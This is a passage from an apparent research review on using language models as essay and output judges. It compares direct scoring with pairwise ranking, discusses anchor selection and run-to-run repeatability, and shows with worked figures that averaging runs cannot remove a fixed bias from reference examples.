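The way researchers turned the judge's output into a score probably explains much of the difference between their results. Landesberg took one whole number from each reply and got ties in most pairs, and most of the gain from pairwise judging came from breaking those ties. Licht and colleagues used a weighted average, which leaves few exact ties. But the scoring method can't explain all of the difference, because Godfrey and colleagues used whole numbers and still found small gaps between scoring and pairwise judging.

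The spread of quality may explain some of the rest. Landesberg's answers came from similar models responding to the same question, so a judge had to notice small differences. Search results range from useful to irrelevant, and campaign advertisements from friendly to hostile. Even coarse scores can put such widely spread items in mostly the right order. A class of competent essays on one question more closely resembles Landesberg's data, which is a reason to rank them by pairs.

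Licht and colleagues also asked about one defined quality at a time, using instructions from the original researchers' codebooks, and gave the judge examples. Landesberg asked for overall quality with four general criteria and no examples. A clearer standard could reduce the judge's need for a second item to compare with. The two-example prompt is meant to work the same way, but neither experiment isolates this effect.

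Ranking by pairs can also fail when there are too few comparisons. In Landesberg's strict test, each answer took part in only three, so one mistaken verdict could change the winner. Judges can contradict themselves too, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Licht and colleagues had roughly 20 to 40 comparisons per text, which gives errors more chance to cancel out, but ranking by pairs still didn't do better than ranking by scores.

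The best judge for comparing pairs may not be the best for giving scores. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges by how well they identified the better of two conversations, first when they compared the two directly and then when they scored each one separately out of ten. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, so they were similar but not identical.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. A useful experiment would have one judge rank the same essays by single scores, by weighted averages and by comparing pairs. It would test each method with and without reference examples, and give each the same budget.

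Cost is a weaker argument against pairwise comparison when the scoring prompt already includes full-length examples. A scoring call with two example essays contains three essays in total, while a pairwise call contains only two. For a class of thirty, scoring each essay eight times with the two-example prompt takes 240 calls and 720 essays' worth of text. Comparing each essay with ten others, in both orders, takes 300 calls and 600 essays' worth. The two-example prompt would be cheaper than these figures suggest if the provider discounts repeated text.

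But comparing pairs alone can't show whether an essay should pass. Adding the same amount to every strength in a Bradley–Terry model changes none of its predictions, so the model can identify the best essay in a class but not whether that essay is any good. A teacher can solve this by including essays that already have marks in the comparisons. Arnaudo and colleagues similarly placed each new exchange on the scale by comparing it with 16 exchanges whose scores they had fixed in advance.

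### One fixed opponent

Comparing every item with the same opponent needs far fewer calls than comparing all pairs. It also requires deciding how good that opponent should be, a decision similar to choosing reference examples. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found that the best and worst opponents gave the least accurate rankings.

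They ranked 22 language models by their responses to 750 requests. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every request, making about 866,000 comparisons in all. The team then checked how close a judge would have come to the full ranking by comparing just one model with all the others.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 with the full ranking when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. Tau was 0.82 when the opponent was o3, the strongest model, and 0.83 when it was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. The choice of opponent also changed agreement with a human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best changed it by 0.18.

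An opponent separates two items only if they get different results against it. Suppose a judge compares each of ten essays with the same opponent and records only wins and losses. The ten essays form 45 pairs.

| Essays that beat the opponent | Essays that lose to it | Pairs of essays separated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 of 45 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 of 45 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 of 45 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 of 45 |

When one opponent beats every other model, wins and losses alone can't rank those models. In the experiment, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 requests. The judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones, which helped separate some models, but comparisons with o3 still separated only 45% of pairs on a typical request, compared with 61% for the best opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference between two models would take about 1,370 requests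 with o3 as the opponent and 1,010 with the best one.

Comparing each essay in a single class with the same opponent would be a poor way to rank them, even if that opponent were of middling quality. The 22 models each had 750 results to average, so small differences could add up to a full ranking. Thirty essays with one result each would fall into only a few groups, such as clear wins, slight wins, ties and losses.

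If the judge only decided whether each essay was better or worse than each example, an ideal and a poor example would be the two worst references a user could pick. Nearly every real essay would be worse than the ideal and better than the poor one, so nearly all would get similar scores in the middle.

But a judge that gives numerical scores can still give one essay an 8 and another a 5 when both fall between the examples. The examples might even help it do this by marking the ends of the scale, which a win-or-loss verdict doesn't use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only comparisons, and ranked whole models instead of single texts. Their result is a good reason to try a middling example, especially one close in quality to most of the items, but it doesn't resolve the mixed results from essay grading.

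### Scoring two items in one prompt

In a method between direct scoring and pairwise judging, the judge sees two items together and scores each, so each item serves as a reference for the other. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tested this on judgements of how authoritative sources are. Averaging each item's scores over all its comparisons gave better rankings than bubble sort, which orders items by the winner of each comparison. Bubble sort acts on one verdict at a time, so a single error can put an item in the wrong place. A Bradley–Terry model would have been a stronger baseline because it uses all the verdicts together.

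A small exploratory trial by philosophybear, in *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, used the same method on 57 entries to a blog's review contest. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus scored the essays in pairs from 0 to 10, with 5 defined as a typical entry. Each essay faced ten opponents and appeared first and second equally often. The average of the two models' rankings had an estimated correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking and placed four of the five finalists in its top five. The blogger chose this method after finding that simple verdicts on which essay was better favoured the first one too strongly, and reasoned that a score without a comparison has no clear standard. The trial did not test separate scores under the same conditions, and the readers' exact ranks were unknown for nearly half the essays. The blogger also had to rerun part of it after discovering that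 some files contained several essays joined together. Scores still bunched away from the ends of the scale, even though the models saw an opponent for each essay and were told to use the whole scale.

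## Whether the same prompt gives the same score twice

A judge can give an essay an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next, even when the prompt and its reference examples stay the same. How often this happens varies widely between judges and tasks, and a score that stays the same may still be wrong. In the closest available test, adding good and bad examples to the prompt made almost no difference to how consistent the scores were between runs.

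### Three judges, three runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three downloadable judges three times each at temperature 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In one task, they decided whether each of about 5,200 summaries was factually consistent with its source. In another, based on MT-Bench, they chose the better of two models' conversations or declared a tie.

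The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the runs, for which 0.8 is the usual threshold.

| Judge | Summaries, no examples | Summaries, ten examples | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

If each judge called half of the summaries inconsistent, these alphas would mean that two runs disagreed on about 34% of summaries for Llama, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Qwen3. On the conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. People found those comparisons hard too, and their alpha with one another was 0.48. No person rated the same conversation twice, so we don't know whether people would repeat their own verdicts more often than the models did.

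The judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with a separate prompt for each. DeepSeek and Qwen3 repeated their ratings of coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three judges repeated their fluency ratings poorly. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that repeatability depends heavily on the quality being rated. Part of the difference may come from the summaries, since alpha is lower when items are nearly equal in quality.

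With ten examples in the prompt, five positive and five negative, alpha fell by about 0.01 or less for every judge, which is too little to matter. The examples also barely improved accuracy, which rose by 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 0.5 for DeepSeek and did not change for Qwen3.

This is the best available evidence on whether good and bad examples make a judge more repeatable, but it used ten examples instead of two, and yes/no labels instead of scores out of ten. Lail and Markham had judges score answers eight times with a two-example prompt, but reported only how accurate the averages were and not how much the eight scores varied. In Thelwall and Mohammadi's test with journal articles, examples tended to widen the range of scores, but the examples usually changed between runs.

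### How repeatable numerical scores are

Studies of numerical scores often report an intraclass correlation. For a single score, this is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between items rather than from rerunning the judge.

Yagubyan used two small OpenAI models at temperature 1 to score each answer 50 times. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. *ReFigBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score scientific figures that AI agents had rebuilt as editable slides. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 scored models' answers for alignment.

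| Judge | Runs | Reliability of a single score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, temperature 0 | 3 | 0.98 |

The judges can't be ranked on these figures, because the tasks, settings and spread of quality all differed. The answers in Yagubyan's study, for instance, scored above 9 out of 10 on average, and such a narrow spread of quality lowers the correlation.

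Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which Yagubyan converts into a margin of ±1.2 points for a single score. The margin is approximate because many scores were close to the top of the scale. Still, if one essay gets an 8 and another gets a 9 from a single run each, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

### Turning off the randomness

Haldar and Hockenmaier also ran the summary task with random sampling turned off, so that each judge always gave the same label. They compared the results with single random runs and with the majority label from three runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

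| Judge | Single run (± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning off the randomness made the judges less accurate. They were clearly less accurate than the majority vote, but the drop from a single run was no larger than the ordinary differences between runs. The safer conclusion is that perfect repeatability did not improve accuracy.

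Suppose a judge assigns essay A a 51% probability of an 8 and a 49% probability of a 7, and assigns essay B the reverse. With randomness off, A always gets an 8 and B always gets a 7. A hundred reruns would show the same one-point gap, although the probability-weighted average scores are 7.51 and 7.49. With randomness on, the scores would vary across reruns, showing that the judge rates the essays almost equally. A slightly different reference example could also swap the two fixed scores, which rerunning the original prompt would not reveal.

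When a judge reasons before answering, as DeepSeek and Qwen3 do, turning off the randomness also limits it to a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the answer it would reach most often. A majority vote draws on several lines of reasoning, which may be why it did better.

Users of commercial models can't fully eliminate the variation between runs, which Lail still found at temperature 0. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 for pairwise judging, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Even at 0, the verdicts on one pair were evenly split.

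A lower temperature also doesn't correct a judge that is too harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this with practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed the average score of each of 11 judges by at most 9 points. Five of those judges scored the essays more than 100 points lower on average than people had.

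### Repeating a score and agreeing with people

Tiwari measured how repeatable language models' scores were and how well they agreed with people's scores of the same answers in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). A very small instruction-trained version of GPT-2 wrote 300 answers to questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two small judge models running on a local computer then scored each answer three times. The judges' prompt described five score ranges in words, and Tiwari did not test a prompt with one ideal and one poor example.

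| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. Each judge gave nearly the same score every time, but their scores explained only about 8% and 12% of the variation in the human averages. Disagreement among the nine people can't explain this, because the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. That is unusually high for ratings of text, and may be because the answers were weak and some could have been plainly wrong.

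The percentages of exact repeats aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with Haldar and Hockenmaier's alphas. Tiwari also doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low setting would have made exact repeats more likely.

On the writing questions, which are the closest to essay grading, the correlations with human judgments were only 0.16 and 0.13. With 60 answers in that group, neither is clearly different from zero. Half of all the answers were no longer than 77 characters, and both judges are small and old by current standards. A current model grading full essays may agree with people much better, but giving the same score twice would not be evidence that it does.

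A judge that repeats its own scores can still disagree with another judge. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on all three runs for 94% of the items, but its alpha with a second judge was only 0.63.

### Why averages are steadier than single scores

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 language models on work for German public authorities, such as summarising documents and answering questions. GPT-4o mini scored some aspects of the results from 0 to 1. To check its repeatability, the team had it score 200 items per task ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. They did not test whether reference examples affected repeatability.

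The average score over 200 items barely changed between runs. Its 95% interval was between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on which of four qualities the judge scored. Scores for individual items varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

The average is steadier because some items score too high on a given run and others too low, and most of these errors cancel. If each item has an independent random error of 0.05, the average of 200 items has an error of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035. That gives a 95% interval about 0.014 wide, similar to the intervals the team measured.

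Even this small uncertainty matters when models' scores are close together. The 39 models' overall summarisation scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, so the average gap between neighbouring models was about 0.008. For question answering, it was less than 0.006. The comparison is rough because these overall scores also include measures that don't use a judge. But Dalerci and colleagues also found that rerunning the judge introduced uncertainty about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. They advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

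In Yorke's reruns, changes in individual outcomes largely cancelled out in the overall score. Three identical runs gave one model overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 against another, although about a fifth of the individual outcomes changed between runs. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Changes were most common where the judge had only a weak preference. A rerun changed 43% of the outcomes that had been ties in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins.

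A class average can stay steady between runs even when individual marks change. If a judge scores thirty essays twice, the average may hardly change while several students pass on one run and fail on the other. Errors in different students' marks can cancel out in the average, but that doesn't make any one student's mark more accurate.

Rankings of similar items can change even when most of the scores repeat, because one changed score can be enough to change which item comes top. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables in three separate runs. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the same output, or the same group of tied outputs, came top in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables.

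Ayyagari found that rankings of whole models were more stable, because each model's position depended on hundreds of items, but that stability still varied by judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top group of models was the same on all ten runs at every cutoff Ayyagari used. With two versions of Claude Sonnet as judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

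### Random error and a fixed shift

Running the prompt several times and averaging the scores reduces the random error for each essay. It does not remove a shift caused by the reference examples, because that shift is present on every run. For one essay, the score can be written as:

```
score on run i    = deserved score + shift + random error on run i
average of n runs = deserved score + shift + average random error
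```

If the random errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, their variances add, so the sum of n errors has a variance of n × s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore s/√n, so averaging four runs halves the random error. The shift is the same on every run, so averaging does not reduce it.

The table uses Yagubyan's figure of 0.6 points for the random error (s) and an invented shift of 0.5 points. The typical total error is √(shift² + s²/n).

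| Runs averaged | Random error | Shift from the references | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the first few runs, nearly all the remaining error comes from the shift. Averaging can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose an essay deserves a 6.8, the pass mark is 7 and the references raise every score by 0.5. The judge's scores will centre on 7.3. If the errors follow a bell curve and the judge doesn't round its scores, the essay wrongly passes about 69% of the time with one run and 98% of the time with the average of 16.

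Averaging is more useful for ranking if the references shift every essay's score by the same amount, because the shift then cancels out when essays are compared, as it would have in Lail's test. Suppose one essay deserves half a point more than another. On the same assumptions, the better essay scores higher about 72% of the time with one run of each and 95% of the time with eight.

Reported reliability also rises with averaging, whether or not there is a shift. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, the reliability of Gemini's scores rose from 0.748 for one run to 0.937 for the average of five. A standard formula predicts exactly this from the single-run figure, r:

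```
reliability of n runs = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
                      = 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748)
                      = 0.937
```

Adding half a point to every score would change neither figure. A reliability of 0.937 means that five more runs of the same prompt would give similar results, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

Across 12 judges scoring Brazilian essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the random error of a single score was about 43 points out of 1,000. Averaging nine runs would reduce that to about 14 points, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to about 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 189 points lower on average than people had, and averaging more runs would not change that. This difference came from the judge, not from reference examples, but averaging would not remove a shift caused by a fixed pair of examples either.

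Comparing a judge's scores with human marks can correct a shift of this kind. When the study estimated each judge's average error from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Much of the error remained because judges also differ in how they mark particular essays. A judge may score too low on average but give one essay too high a score on every run. Subtracting the same number from every score can't correct that, and neither can averaging repeated runs. Some of the remaining error may also come from the human marks, since each essay had only one published set of scores.

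Using different example pairs across runs can reduce the part of the shift that depends on the choice of pair. Suppose different pairs shift a score by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the random error of each run is again 0.6. Averaging twelve runs with one pair leaves a typical error of √(0.5² + 0.6²/12), or 0.53 points. Averaging three runs with each of four pairs also takes twelve calls, but leaves √(0.5²/4 + 0.6²/12), or 0.30 points. Any shift common to all four pairs would remain.
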